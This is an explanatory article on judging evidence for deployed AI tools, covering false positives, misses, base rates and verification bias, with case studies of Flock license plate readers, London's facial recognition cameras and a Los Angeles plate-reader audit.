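# Success Stories and Error Rates in the Evidence for Deployed AI Tools

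## How false positives, misses and base rates work

Police forces, hospitals and other organisations use AI tools to pick out cases that need attention, such as a wanted car in traffic or a scan that shows a tumour, and to write records such as police reports and clinical notes. The people who sell or adopt a tool nearly always have some evidence that it works, ranging from a story about one arrest to a controlled trial. Some kinds of evidence contain much more information about the tool's mistakes than others. The arithmetic for judging this evidence is old, comes largely from medical testing, and needs only multiplication and division.

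Suppose a hospital manager or a police chief is deciding whether to buy a tool, and the vendor describes ten memorable cases in which it correctly flagged something the staff would have overlooked. Even if all ten stories are true, the buyer still doesn't know how many other flags were wrong, how many real cases the tool missed, or whether it went through a thousand cases or ten million to produce those ten.

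### The four outcomes

A tool that answers yes or no for each case can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. In the table below, a target is a case the tool is meant to find.

| | The case is a target | The case is not a target |
|---|---|---|
| The tool flags it | Correct alert (true positive) | False positive |
| The tool does not flag it | Miss (false negative) | Correct non-alert (true negative) |

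Anyone who has the four counts can work out the usual measures of performance, as Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, set out for algorithms that search health records. Four measures matter most here:

- The base rate is the share of all cases examined that are targets.
- Sensitivity is the share of targets that the tool flags: correct alerts divided by correct alerts plus misses.
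- The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that the tool flags: false positives divided by false positives plus correct non-alerts.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct: correct alerts divided by all alerts. Medical papers call it positive predictive value.

A rate is a count divided by a total, called the denominator, such as the number of scans, alerts, patients or miles. A count without a denominator, such as ten solved cases or ten wrongful arrests, is not a rate. The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both concern wrong alerts, but they have different denominators. The denominator of the false positive rate is everyone the tool should have left alone, while that of precision is all the alerts. An officer or doctor looking at an alert needs to know the precision.

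### Why precision depends on the base rate

Bayes' formula, a standard rule of probability, gives the precision from the other three measures:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − base rate) × false positive rate)]

The numerator is the share of all cases that are targets and get flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share that are non-targets and get flagged. When targets are rare, non-targets are so numerous that even a tiny error rate among them can produce far more false alerts than correct ones.

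In an invented example, a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% examines 1,000,000 cases. The cases include 100 targets in one situation and 10,000 in the other.

| | 100 targets | 10,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.01% | 1% |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 9,000 |
| Misses | 10 | 1,000 |
| False positives | about 1,000 | 990 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 90% |

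Eleven of every twelve alerts are wrong when there are 100 targets, compared with one in ten when there are 10,000. The tool is the same in both columns, and a vendor could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of one in a thousand in either case. The second column has higher precision but also a hundred times as many missed targets, so high precision doesn't mean few misses.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, rearranges the formula to show how accurate a tool has to be. Dividing the sensitivity by the false positive rate gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the tool flags a target than a non-target. For half the alerts to be correct, this ratio has to equal the number of non-targets per target, which is 99 at a base rate of 1%. The invented tool has a ratio of 900, well above 99 but far below the 9,999 needed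 at a base rate of one in 10,000. For half of its alerts to be correct at that lower base rate, with the same sensitivity, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

Pollanen proves that a vendor can't help by recalibrating the scores if the cases stay in the same order, because the likelihood ratio at each cut-off stays the same. A stricter cut-off may well help, but it generally removes some correct alerts along with the false ones.

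The same arithmetic applies to software that detects AI-written essays. In an illustration in *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a detector checks 10,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI. It catches 95 of those and wrongly flags 495 human-written essays, so its precision, the share of flagged essays that AI wrote, is about 16%. If AI had written half of the essays, precision would be 95% at the same error rates.

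These are made-up numbers, and it is unusual to be able to check the effect on real data, because somebody has to know the truth about every detection. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, had such a case. Their detector scanned share-index futures prices for the sudden moves that follow economic announcements, and official release dates let them sort every detection into real and false. They ran it on three sets of dates:

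- On the US Federal Reserve's meeting dates, all of which had an announcement, none of the 126 detections was false.
- On the first Friday of each month, when 82% of dates had one, 11 of 122 were false.
- On business days 6 to 16 of each month, when about 10% had one, 487 of 596 were false.

Someone who averaged the precision on the first two sets would have predicted 95.5% on the third, but the actual figure was 18.3%. Huang and colleagues conclude that testing a detector where nearly every case is a target reveals almost nothing about how it will do where targets are rare, because even a bad detector looks excellent in such a test.

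Textbooks usually treat sensitivity as a fixed property of a test. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* does too, but notes that it can vary somewhat in practice. It varied a lot in the futures data, where the counts give a sensitivity of 90% on the Federal Reserve dates and about two-thirds on the other two sets. So a buyer who puts a vendor's sensitivity into Bayes' formula gets an estimate, and should want to know what sort of cases the vendor measured it on.

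Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that a tool gets right, is of little use for rare targets. With 100 targets in the million, the invented tool is right about 99.9% of the time. A tool that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time but would find none of the targets. For rare events, *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, recommends reporting precision, false alerts, misses, the number of alerts per specimen tested and the work of checking alerts by hand.

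### What ten successes leave open

The vendor's ten solved cases are consistent with either column of the example, because the vendor could pick ten good stories from 90 correct alerts or from 9,000. They are also consistent with a tool that has no ability at all. A tool that flagged a tenth of all cases at random would catch about ten of the 100 targets and raise nearly 100,000 false alerts.

How the vendor chose the cases matters more than how few there are. If somebody had drawn ten alerts at random and found all ten correct, the buyer would have learned a lot, because ten random alerts would all be correct about 35% of the time at 90% precision and less than once in a billion draws at 8%. But a vendor who searches the records for successes will find ten at either precision. The stories show that the tool can produce a correct alert, which is worth knowing about a new tool, but they don't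 show how often it does.

Stories of failure have the same weakness. Each column contains around 1,000 false positives, so a critic could find ten wrongful stops in either, and those ten cases would not help distinguish the two situations.

### Which errors come to light

People notice some errors much more readily than others, so a buyer can't reliably fill in the four-outcome table just by recording errors as people notice them.

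A silent failure is an error that raises no alarm when it happens. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classifies failures by how they are discovered. A failure is immediate if an alert goes off within minutes, delayed if people find it within hours or days, and silent if it is revealed weeks to months later by an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Error records therefore undercount silent failures. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the systems that run language models, warns that silent failures are scarce in fault reports because most organisations have no way to notice them, so their scarcity doesn't show that they are rare. Wu (2026) compiled a list of silent failures in *When Errors Become Narratives* and points out that it omits any that are still silent, so even this list is incomplete by an unknown amount.

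False positives tend to surface because an alert makes somebody act. An officer stops a driver or a doctor orders a biopsy, which often reveals the error. A wrongly stopped driver also has a reason to complain. After a miss, the car drives on or the patient goes home, and the case looks exactly like one that was correctly left unflagged. If there are 100 targets in a million cases and the tool misses ten, those ten lie among nearly 999,000 unflagged cases. Someone checking these at random would have to go through about 100,000 for each miss they found. Other ways of estimating misses take less work, but somebody has to decide to use them.

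False positives tend to be easier to discover than misses, but there are exceptions. A missed tumour may grow until the patient comes back, though someone then has to recheck the old scan to learn that the tool missed it. A false positive can stay hidden if a patient is treated for an illness they never had and feels well afterwards, because everyone credits the treatment.

People get similar feedback on their own judgement. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, note that an employer typically can't observe how rejected applicants would have done. They also describe a waiter who gives better service to customers he expects to tip well. If better service brings better tips, his predictions come true whether or not he can judge customers. A high base rate can also make poor judgement look good, since almost any choice then turns out well. Using a formal model, Einhorn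 and Hogarth found that people could become and remain overconfident in this way under a wide range of conditions. An organisation that follows up only its tool's alerts gets the same kind of feedback.

A missing alert can also discourage people from looking. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI that advises clinicians, proposes the term "AI omission trust" for the habit of treating a missing alert as evidence that the patient is safe, regardless of how often the tool has missed cases. The proposal is theoretical and rests on the argument that the more clinicians trust a tool, the more they will read into a missing alert. The invented example suggests why experience wouldn't correct the habit. With 100 targets in the million, an unflagged case is a non-target about 99,999 times in 100,000, so people who feel reassured are almost always right. But that is mostly because targets are rare,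 and people would have nearly as much reason to trust a tool that never flagged anything.

Verification bias arises when people check the truth mainly for the cases the tool flagged. Most misses then go unchecked, so the tool's sensitivity looks higher than it is.

Screening for prostate cancer works this way. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood test exceeds a threshold, and *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* points out that this leaves little information on how many of the other men have cancer. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, the bias makes both sensitivity and the false positive rate too high. The false positive rate makes the tool look worse than it is because correct non-alerts go uncounted, as misses do. In the invented example, an evaluator who checked only the alerts would count 90 correct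 alerts, about 1,000 false positives and no misses. The sensitivity and the false positive rate would both come out at 100%. Only the precision, about 8%, would be right, because it depends on the alerts alone.

Milder versions of this problem are harder to spot. In *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Arifin and Yusof (2025) analyse data from 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Only 471 of them went on to have the definitive test for coronary artery disease, and 427 of those had a positive scan. In this group, the scan caught 195 of the 200 people with the disease, a sensitivity of 97.5%. But five of the 44 tested patients with a negative scan had the disease, and most patients with a negative scan never had the definitive test. We can't assume the same rate among the untested patients, because doctors may have sent the more worrying patients for testing,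 but the missed cases still make 97.5% hard to believe.

### Tools that write text

Tools that draft clinical notes or police reports make a similar pair of errors, although they don't sort cases into yes and no. An invention, which is text that the source doesn't support, resembles a false positive, and an omission resembles a miss. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of AI-written discharge instructions for hospital patients, defines an omission as the absence of important clinical information that the reference text contains and safe care requires. It defines a hallucination, the usual word for an invention, as added clinical information that the reference neither contains nor implies.

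False positives and false negatives do not correspond exactly to additions and omissions. *A multi-agent large language model (LLM) platform for structured medical anamnesis* reports a test, on 100 scenarios, of a tool that takes patients' histories. The evaluators counted 23 false-positive elements and 35 false-negative ones. Of these 58 errors, 31 were omissions and 18 were unsupported additions. The other nine included three in which the tool reversed a finding, which both puts a false statement into the record and keeps a true one out.

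For text written by a tool, a reasonable counterpart to precision is the share of its statements that the source supports, and a reasonable counterpart to sensitivity is the share of the required content that the text includes. The false positive rate has no counterpart, because nobody can count all the false statements the tool could have written but didn't. Evaluators have to use errors per note or per sentence instead. If a long note and a short one contain the same number of errors, they have the same error rate per note, but the long one has a lower rate per sentence.

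Invented text is also harder to notice than a false alarm. It doesn't immediately lead an officer to stop someone, and it looks like the true sentences around it. Wu uses the term "fail-plausible" for a system that turns an internal error into false text that is fluent and fits its context. In written records, both false positives and misses can therefore go unnoticed, and a reader needs the recording or other source the tool worked from to find them.

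## Success stories and headline accuracy figures

Organisations that want to present an AI tool in a good light rarely have to make anything up. They can choose true facts that leave the errors out, and they tend to do it in one of these ways:

- They tell the story of a selected case, such as one arrest, or one town during the months when its crime figures looked best.
- They give a count with no denominator, such as the number of crimes solved.
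- They give an accuracy figure for one component, such as how well a camera reads the characters on a number plate, and not for the alerts that police act on.
- They divide the errors by the largest total available, such as every face a camera scanned, which gives the smallest rate.

All four appear in the publicity for two policing tools, the license plate readers made by the US company Flock Safety and the facial recognition cameras used by London's Metropolitan Police. The Metropolitan Police has much better evidence for its publicity than Flock does.

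### What one success can show

In July 2025 the Metropolitan Police set up cameras in Lewisham, in south-east London, to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The cameras picked out a registered sex offender whom a court had banned from hiding his browsing history. Officers found that he was using a private browsing app, and he went to prison for 20 months. The story comes from *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the force's press statement about its annual report on the cameras.

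One case like this shows that the whole process can work. Somebody had put the man on the watchlist because of the court order, the software matched his face in a public place, and officers were near enough to stop him and knew what to check. Any of these steps might have failed, so the story is useful to another force considering buying the system. It also shows what that force would need besides the cameras.

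The story doesn't show that the police needed the cameras to catch him. They keep the addresses of registered sex offenders, so they could presumably have checked this man by visiting him. Another of the Met's stories is better evidence that the cameras were needed. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025, the cameras picked out a man the courts had wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman. Ordinary police work hadn't found him in that time, so he probably wouldn't have been caught that week without the cameras. But neither story contains any information about false positives or misses.

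Flock leases cameras that read license plates to police. *Clocking Flock*, an article in the trade magazine *Security Management*, reports that about 7,000 US law enforcement agencies are customers. One of the success stories Flock promoted was San Marino, a wealthy town in Los Angeles County that installed the cameras in June 2020. Residential burglaries there fell from 32 in the first five months of 2020 to seven in the same months of 2021, and Flock advertised a 70% fall in all crime.

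Forbes' *Flock Installed AI Cameras In This Small City* (2024) compared whole years instead. San Marino had 60 residential burglaries in 2019, before the cameras, and 63 in 2023. Serious crimes went from 230 to 231. The police chief told Forbes that the 70% figure was inaccurate, but said the cameras had helped his officers find suspects and drop false leads.

The reporters found a similar problem in Dayton, Ohio, where Flock credited its cameras with a 43% fall in crime in one neighbourhood. But that figure covers 2018 to 2020, and the cameras only arrived in March 2020. From 2019 to 2020, crime there fell by 28%.

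These checks show that Flock chose flattering periods, but the cameras may still have reduced crime. Burglaries in San Marino might have risen further without them, and a change from 60 to 63 is well within the ordinary variation of a small town. Flock told Forbes that it used such cases to illustrate how different communities use the cameras, and that it did not claim other cities would see the same fall.

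### Flock's claim to help solve a tenth of reported crime

Flock also published a national figure in February 2024. Flock Safety's *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* (2024) put the number of crimes solved using its technology at over 700,000 a year. The page was still on the company's website in October 2026.

The company outlined its method in Flock Safety's *How Many Crimes Do Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs) Solve, Anyway?*:

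1. From April to June 2023, it surveyed its police customers about the crimes they had solved, leaving out minor offences.
2. It discarded answers that did not meet its criteria, which left 123 agencies.
3. It combined these answers with FBI crime data and used regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with several others, to find out which agencies cleared more crimes with the help of plate readers. (Police call a case cleared when they count it as solved.)
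4. It applied the results to all its customers and added up the totals.

The sample is an obvious weakness. Agencies that keep good records of their successes with Flock and send them to the company may well get more out of the cameras than other customers do. The fourth step then applies their results to all the others. Sarah Brayne, a sociologist who studies police surveillance, told Forbes that this was like predicting an election after talking only to your friends. Forbes showed the work to six criminal justice academics, including Brayne, and all of them objected to its conclusions or to the marketing based on them. Jeffrey Fagan, a law professor at Columbia University, doubted that the paper would pass peer review.

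The phrase "solved using" can also cover crimes that police might have solved without the cameras. If a detective already has a named suspect and looks up the suspect's car to confirm a detail, the department can count the crime as solved using Flock. A survey of solved cases can't show whether nearly all of the counted crimes or only a small fraction would have gone unsolved without the cameras.

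The regression doesn't settle this either. In its best-known result, one more Flock camera per officer is associated with a 9.1% higher clearance rate. For a department of 100 officers, that means 100 more cameras. The result is a correlation among customers, and departments that buy more cameras may differ in other ways that help them solve crimes. Flock adjusted for some characteristics of the agencies and their areas, but it could adjust only for what it had measured. Security Informed, a trade website, carried a version that presents the correlation as a prediction, saying a typical agency that adds the cameras "may expect" the increase.

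Accounts differ on who was responsible for the study. According to IPVM, which covers the video surveillance industry, both listed authors worked for Flock, and the paper acknowledged the "consultation" of two academics, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University and Richard Helfers of the University of Texas at Tyler. Forbes counted the two academics among the authors. Techdirt's very hostile commentary, *Studies Show Flock’s ALPRs Reduce Crime* (2024), quotes Flock's publicity as referring to "independent criminology research experts".

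A month after the announcement, Nhan said in 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime* that he "would have done things much differently". He had also found that the information police departments collect was too varied and incomplete for any meaningful statistical analysis, and had changed his plans for further research as a result. This objection is more serious than the outside academics' general scepticism, because Flock's estimate depended on what police departments could report about their own cases.

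Nhan's next study was to rely on interviews and case studies, which risked the same selection problem. Techdirt quotes 404 Media's account of emails in which Flock recommended particular police departments to the two researchers. In one email, Nhan told a department that he would like to see data with a "big swing" between the periods before and after it adopted Flock. If researchers choose departments because they had a large change, they will find a large change regardless of what happened in other departments.

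Flock Safety nevertheless increased its figure in *Shaping a safer New Mexico, together* (2025), a handout for state legislators. The handout said the share of reported crime solved using Flock had grown to 15%, or more than 2,800 crimes a day. A footnote attributed the method to "the TCU study", although Nhan, the TCU academic, had distanced himself from that study the year before. The footnote also said the data were proprietary and might not be fully representative.

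Flock Safety bases its current figures on a new survey, which it describes in *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026). The company opens the document by complaining that debate about police technology relies too much on anecdotes, whether success stories or cases of misuse. Nearly 700 agencies in 43 states responded to the survey. Flock estimates from their answers that its products helped with 20% of the cases that police cleared in its customers' areas, and supported about 1 million investigations in 2025.

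This is better evidence than the 2024 study in some ways. The sample is larger, Flock explains more of its method, and it calls the estimate of 1 million "directional" rather than an audited total. But agencies that don't track how often Flock helps them were allowed to estimate a percentage, and Flock used 307 such estimates for the 20% figure. It then weighted each answer by the agency's FBI crime figures, which it says gives the result an objective basis. The weighting stops a small town from counting as much as a large city, but it can't correct a bad guess. If a police chief guesses 20% and the truth is 5%, multiplying the guess by an exact number of cleared cases gives four times the true number.

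The million investigations include cases in which officers searched for a car without solving anything, help given to neighbouring departments, and drone flights, so the figure is not a count of solved crimes. Flock's chief executive said that the technology had "solved" 1 million crimes, but CBS News' *Flock's CEO claims its tech "solved" 1 million crimes last year* (2026) reported that the company's own methodology undercuts this claim.

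The 20% is not directly comparable with the earlier 10% and 15%, because it is a share of cleared cases in places that use Flock rather than of all reported crime in the country. Flock says its customers' areas account for a little over 40% of national crime, and that most reported crimes go unsolved. If at most half are cleared, the cases cleared with Flock's help come to at most about 40% × 50% × 20%, or 4%, of reported crime. This comparison is rough, since the old and new surveys may cover different offences and Flock counts help to neighbouring departments separately. Even so, the company's newest evidence seems to support a national share well below the one it advertised in 2024. Flock now also cites Flock Safety (2026), its summary of an independent before-and-after study of vehicle theft in 216 agencies, which is a different and stronger kind of evidence.

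### From characters to plates to alerts

Flock's accuracy figures measure individual parts of its license plate recognition system. A camera captures an image of the plate, software reads the characters and identifies the issuing state, and the system then compares the result with a hot list of wanted plates. *How an Automatic License Plate Recognition System Works* (Lieberman, 2026), a page on Flock's website, reports figures of over 98% for capturing plates, over 96% for "OCR accuracy" (optical character recognition, or reading the letters and digits) and over 97% for identifying the state.

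A license plate reading is useful only if every character is correct, so a small error rate per character becomes a larger error rate per plate. If the software is equally accurate on every character and errors are independent, the chance of reading a seven-character plate correctly is the accuracy per character raised to the seventh power.

| Characters read correctly | Seven-character plates read correctly |
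|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 99% | 93.2% |
| 98% | 86.8% |
| 96% | 75.1% |

*Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, a blog post by the public relations firm Red Banyan, treats the 96% accuracy figure for Flock as accuracy per character, which would mean that about one plate in four contains an error. If the software also gets the state wrong on 3% of plates, the share it reads completely correctly falls to about 73%.

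This doesn't fit easily with another of Flock's figures, reported in the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026), that its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates that pass. The institute is a legal group whose lawyers are suing two cities over plate readers. As the table shows, reading 93% of plates correctly would require about 99% accuracy per character. Red Banyan notes that Flock has not publicly reconciled the two figures or published the method behind its accuracy claims.

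Both could be true in at least two ways. Errors may cluster, because mud or glare often spoils several characters on the same plate. At 96% accuracy per character, 100 seven-character plates would have 28 wrong characters. Those errors could be spread over 28 plates or confined to four, so the share of plates read correctly could be anywhere from 72% to 96%. A share of 93% would mean that the seven misread plates had four wrong characters each on average.

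Lieberman doesn't define Flock's 96%, so it may instead be a share of whole plates. Multiplying it by the 98% of plates that the cameras capture gives 94%, which is close to 93%. A buyer can't tell from the published figures whether the system fails on about one plate in 14 or one in four.

Even an exact accuracy figure per plate wouldn't tell the buyer what share of alerts are correct. A misread plate causes a false alert only if the wrong characters match an entry on the hot list. Usually they don't, so the software misses the car if it was wanted, and otherwise nothing happens. How often they match depends on the length of the list and on which characters the software confuses. The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how many wanted cars drive past.

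Critics can misuse a component figure too. The Institute for Justice multiplies Flock's 7% error rate by the 20 billion plates its cameras read each month to get well over 1 billion inaccurate readings. The arithmetic is correct, but hardly any of those errors would set off an alert, and some of the 7% may be plates that the camera never captured.

Red Banyan uses invented numbers to illustrate how most plate reader alerts can be wrong when few passing cars are wanted. If one passing car in 1,000 is wanted, and the software misreads one in 400 of the others as a plate on the hot list, 71% of the alerts are wrong. The firm seems to have chosen these numbers to match a real result, since police in Roseville, California, found that misread plates caused 71% of 1,427 Flock alerts (Carscoops, 2026). Alerts can also be wrong when the software reads the plate correctly. 404 Media reports that 161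 alerts in Los Angeles over two months correctly matched the hot list but concerned cars that were not stolen, because the information on the list was wrong or out of date.

Flock claims that only nine of every 1 million alerts it sends to police are flagged as inaccurate, according to Security Management, which could not verify the figure. An error is flagged only if someone notices it and tells Flock, and an officer who sees a misread digit in the photograph may drive on without reporting it. When the Roseville police checked, they counted about 1,000 misread alerts. If all of these had been flagged, Flock would have needed to send more than 110 million alerts to keep the rate down to nine in a million. The figure probably reflects how often customers report errors, since an actual error rate that low is hard to believe.

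The Institute for Justice has also collected stories of failure from press reports and court records. It found at least 27 cases since 2018 in which police wrongly stopped or arrested people after a plate reader alert, and it believes there were more. Like Flock's solved crimes, these cases have no denominator, but they show how an error can lead to harm. In nearly two-thirds of them, officers pointed guns at innocent people before realising the mistake. Only about a third of the errors came from the machine, and the rest came from people entering wrong information or misinterpreting what the system showed.

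### Two denominators for the same ten errors

According to the London Metropolitan Police's annual report, the force's facial recognition cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces from September 2024 to September 2025 and raised 2,077 alerts, ten of which were false. Police made 962 arrests as a result of the deployments.

The force gave a false alert rate of 0.0003% in its press statement. This is ten false alerts divided by 3,147,436 faces, which comes to 0.00032%, or about one in 315,000. Dividing the same ten false alerts by the 2,077 total alerts gives 0.48%, or one in 208. The second rate is about 1,500 times the first, although both describe the same cameras over the same year.

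The rate per face matters most to passers-by, and the rate per alert matters most to officers. The rate per face is nearly the same as the false positive rate, because hardly any passers-by are on the watchlist. The rate per alert is also reassuring in this case, since 0.48% means a precision of 99.5%.

The share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to the local news site South West Londoner, which used the force's deployment records.

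The Met deserves credit for publishing the number of alerts, because nobody outside the force could work out the precision without it. But its public statements tend to use only the larger denominator, the number of faces. The press statement and the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* both left out the 2,077 alerts. In the latter, the commissioner, Mark Rowley, mentioned 12 false alerts among more than three million faces "last year".

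A correct alert means that the system identified the right person, not that police had a reason to arrest them. There were 2,067 correct alerts and 962 arrests, so fewer than half of the correct alerts can have led to an arrest. The campaign group Big Brother Watch complained that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025). That is consistent with the figures, but some people are on the watchlist so that police can check whether they are obeying a court order. At the Notting Hill Carnival, for example, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. Precision doesn't measure whether the other 27 stops were worthwhile, which depends on the purpose of the watchlist.

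The ten false alerts had mild consequences. Officers didn't stop four of the people at all and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. A false alert on Shaun Thompson in February 2024, before the period in the report, had worse consequences. South West Londoner reports that officers held him for 30 minutes and threatened him with arrest even though he showed them several identity documents. Thompson and Big Brother Watch took the force to court over its use of the technology and lost. Neither his case nor the Carnival arrest, which followed a correct alert, shows how false or correct alerts usually turn out.

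None of these figures includes misses. A police force that required a closer match between faces could improve both of its published rates while missing more of the people it was looking for.

### The same rate per face without a single correct alert

A smaller trial shows how little the rate per face can reveal about a system's usefulness. The British Transport Police tried live facial recognition at some of London's busiest stations. They scanned over 330,000 faces and got one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), which relays a report in the newspaper Metro. The false alert rate was 0.0003% of faces scanned, the same figure that the Met advertised, but the precision was zero because the only alert was wrong.

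Western Australia's police ran a larger trial at 43 locations from June to October 2026. They scanned about 1.38 million faces, made 122 arrests and counted nine wrong alerts, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face recognition software. The police gave the error rate as 0.00065%, again as a share of faces scanned. Officers spoke to all nine people and arrested none. CaraComp doesn't give the number of correct alerts, but if each arrest followed a separate correct alert, there were at least 122, and at most nine in 131 alerts were wrong.

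| | Metropolitan Police | British Transport Police | Western Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 3,147,436 | about 330,000 | about 1.38 million |
| Correct alerts | 2,067 | 0 | probably at least 122 |
| False alerts | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| False alerts as a share of faces | 0.00032% | 0.0003% | 0.00065% |
| False alerts as a share of alerts | 0.48% | 100% | probably at most 7% |

The railway trial had the best rate per face of the three, but it was the only one that found nobody. The Australian cameras had the worst rate per face and led to 122 arrests.

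The precision of zero also needs care because it rests on a single alert. A system whose alerts are right 90% of the time would still have a one in ten chance of getting a single alert wrong. The lack of any correct alert among 330,000 faces is more informative. The Met's cameras raised a correct alert for about every 1,500 faces, and at that rate the railway cameras would have raised more than 200. This difference is far too large to be due to chance. Perhaps the watchlist was short, or few of the people on it took trains from those stations while the cameras were running, or the system failed to recognise those who did. A buyer would draw very different conclusions from each explanation, but the published counts don't show which is correct.

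### Whether ten errors can show bias

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts concerned Black people, and Big Brother Watch told the BBC that it found this disturbing. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalances were not statistically significant.

The sample is certainly small. By the usual statistical standard, eight out of ten is compatible with a long-run share of anywhere from about 44% to 97%. But ten cases can still be informative, depending on what they are compared with. If 20% of the faces scanned belonged to Black people and the system was equally likely to flag anyone by mistake, eight or more of ten false alerts would concern Black people less than once in 10,000 times. If the share was 50%, it would happen about once in 18 times. So, when the comparison is with all faces scanned, the Met's reply holds only if close to half of them belonged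 to Black people.

That is possible in some places, since the Met says it sends the cameras to areas with more crime, but neither its press statement nor the BBC's article gives the share. The Met may instead have compared the false alerts with all alerts, which could give a different answer.

The makeup of the watchlist could also cause an imbalance, even if the software has no fault. A false alert happens when a passer-by resembles somebody on it. If the list contains many Black people, a Black passer-by is compared with more faces that might look similar, and so is more likely to be wrongly matched. The cause makes no difference to the person officers stop, but to fix the problem, a police force would need to know whether to change the software or the list.

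The Met also relies on laboratory tests by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, which it says found the system accurate and balanced across ethnic groups and sexes at the settings the force uses. A laboratory is a better place to test the software because it can compare far more pairs of faces than the number of errors a police force will ever record. But it can't reproduce a particular day's watchlist or the mix of people on a particular street. To check their effect, the force would have to record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists and the crowds it scans. With ten or 12 false alerts a year, it would also need several years of records to measure a difference between groups unless that difference was very large.

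## Audits that follow alerts to their outcome

The Metropolitan Police could report that ten of its 2,077 facial recognition alerts were false because somebody had recorded what happened after each one. Many organisations keep no such record, or keep it so badly that an auditor has to reconstruct the outcomes later. An alert audit of this kind is the most direct way to measure a tool's precision. The auditor has to do four things:

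1. Take every alert from a fixed period, or a random sample of them, so that nobody can pick the flattering ones.
2. Identify duplicates, since one car or one bang can set off several alerts.
3. Establish whether each alert was correct, using evidence other than the alert itself.
4. Sort the wrong alerts by cause, because a misread plate and an out-of-date police record need different repairs.

The hard part of these audits is establishing whether an alert was correct. A photograph usually shows whether a camera misread a plate, but there may be no evidence left on a street to determine whether a bang was a gunshot.

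### "One in three" in Los Angeles

Los Angeles police use plate readers from three companies. About 1,500 patrol cars have an Axon camera as part of their video system, about 140 cars have a Motorola camera on the roof, and Motorola and Flock cameras stand on poles around the city. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) covers August and September 2025, when the department's cameras read 210,568,103 plates.

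The inspector general could follow up only the alerts from Axon's in-car cameras, about 50,180 in all, because only Axon's software lets officers record what they did about an alert. Dividing that number by the 210 million reads would not give a meaningful alert rate, because the reads come from all the department's cameras.

The alerts concerned only 5,911 distinct plates, or more than eight alerts per plate. When several patrol cars drive to the same scene, each camera reads the wanted plate and raises its own alert. The inspector general reported these outcomes:

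| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Officers confirmed the plate and recorded no action, or recorded nothing | 4,575 |
| Officers confirmed the plate but recorded an action that didn't match what happened | 1,182 |
| Police recovered a stolen car | 337 |
| The car turned out not to be stolen | 161 |
| Police found a stolen plate on a car nobody had reported stolen | 24 |
| Police stopped the car and arrested someone | 68 stops, 74 arrests |

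These figures add up to more than 5,911, so some categories must overlap or count alerts rather than plates. The inspector general warned that the data did not completely or accurately measure what officers had done.

News coverage turned the table into an error rate. Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* reported a rate of 32.3% and repeated another site's conclusion that officers had a one in three chance of pulling over an innocent driver. The rate is 161 cars that weren't stolen divided by 498, the total of those cars and the 337 that police recovered. That total leaves out more than 5,400 plates, but even Red Banyan, whose blog post defends the cameras on this point, describes it as if it covered all the alerts in the audit.

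Dividing by all 5,911 plates gives a much lower rate, 2.7%, but it is no more reliable. It would be the true error rate only if every other plate belonged on the hot list, and nobody checked that. Axon's software enters "no action taken" whenever an officer selects nothing. The officer may have been busy with another call and ignored the alert, or may have looked up the plate, learned that the owner already had the car back, and driven on. In the second case the alert was false, but it would be counted among the 4,575, not the 161.

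The share of false alerts among all the plates may not be one in three, because officers probably didn't follow up alerts at random or record both kinds of result equally well. They can look up a plate before deciding whether to act, which should steer them towards cars that really are stolen. An officer who has recovered a stolen car also has more reason to record the outcome than one who found nothing wrong. Both tendencies would make the real share of false alerts higher than one in three. But the 337 recoveries may not include the 68 stops that ended in arrests, most of them for taking cars. Adding all 68 to the total would lower the share to 28%.

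The inspector general has clear evidence that faulty records caused the 161 errors, because officers had confirmed that the camera read the plate correctly. In California's statewide database, a stolen car stays listed until the police agency that entered it removes it. The county sheriff's entries also have no automatic expiry date, whereas the Los Angeles police's own manual entries lapse after three days. An owner who recovers a stolen car can therefore drive it for some time while every plate reader in the city flags it. In its reply, quoted in 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*, the police department attributed most such cases to delays by other police agencies or by owners.

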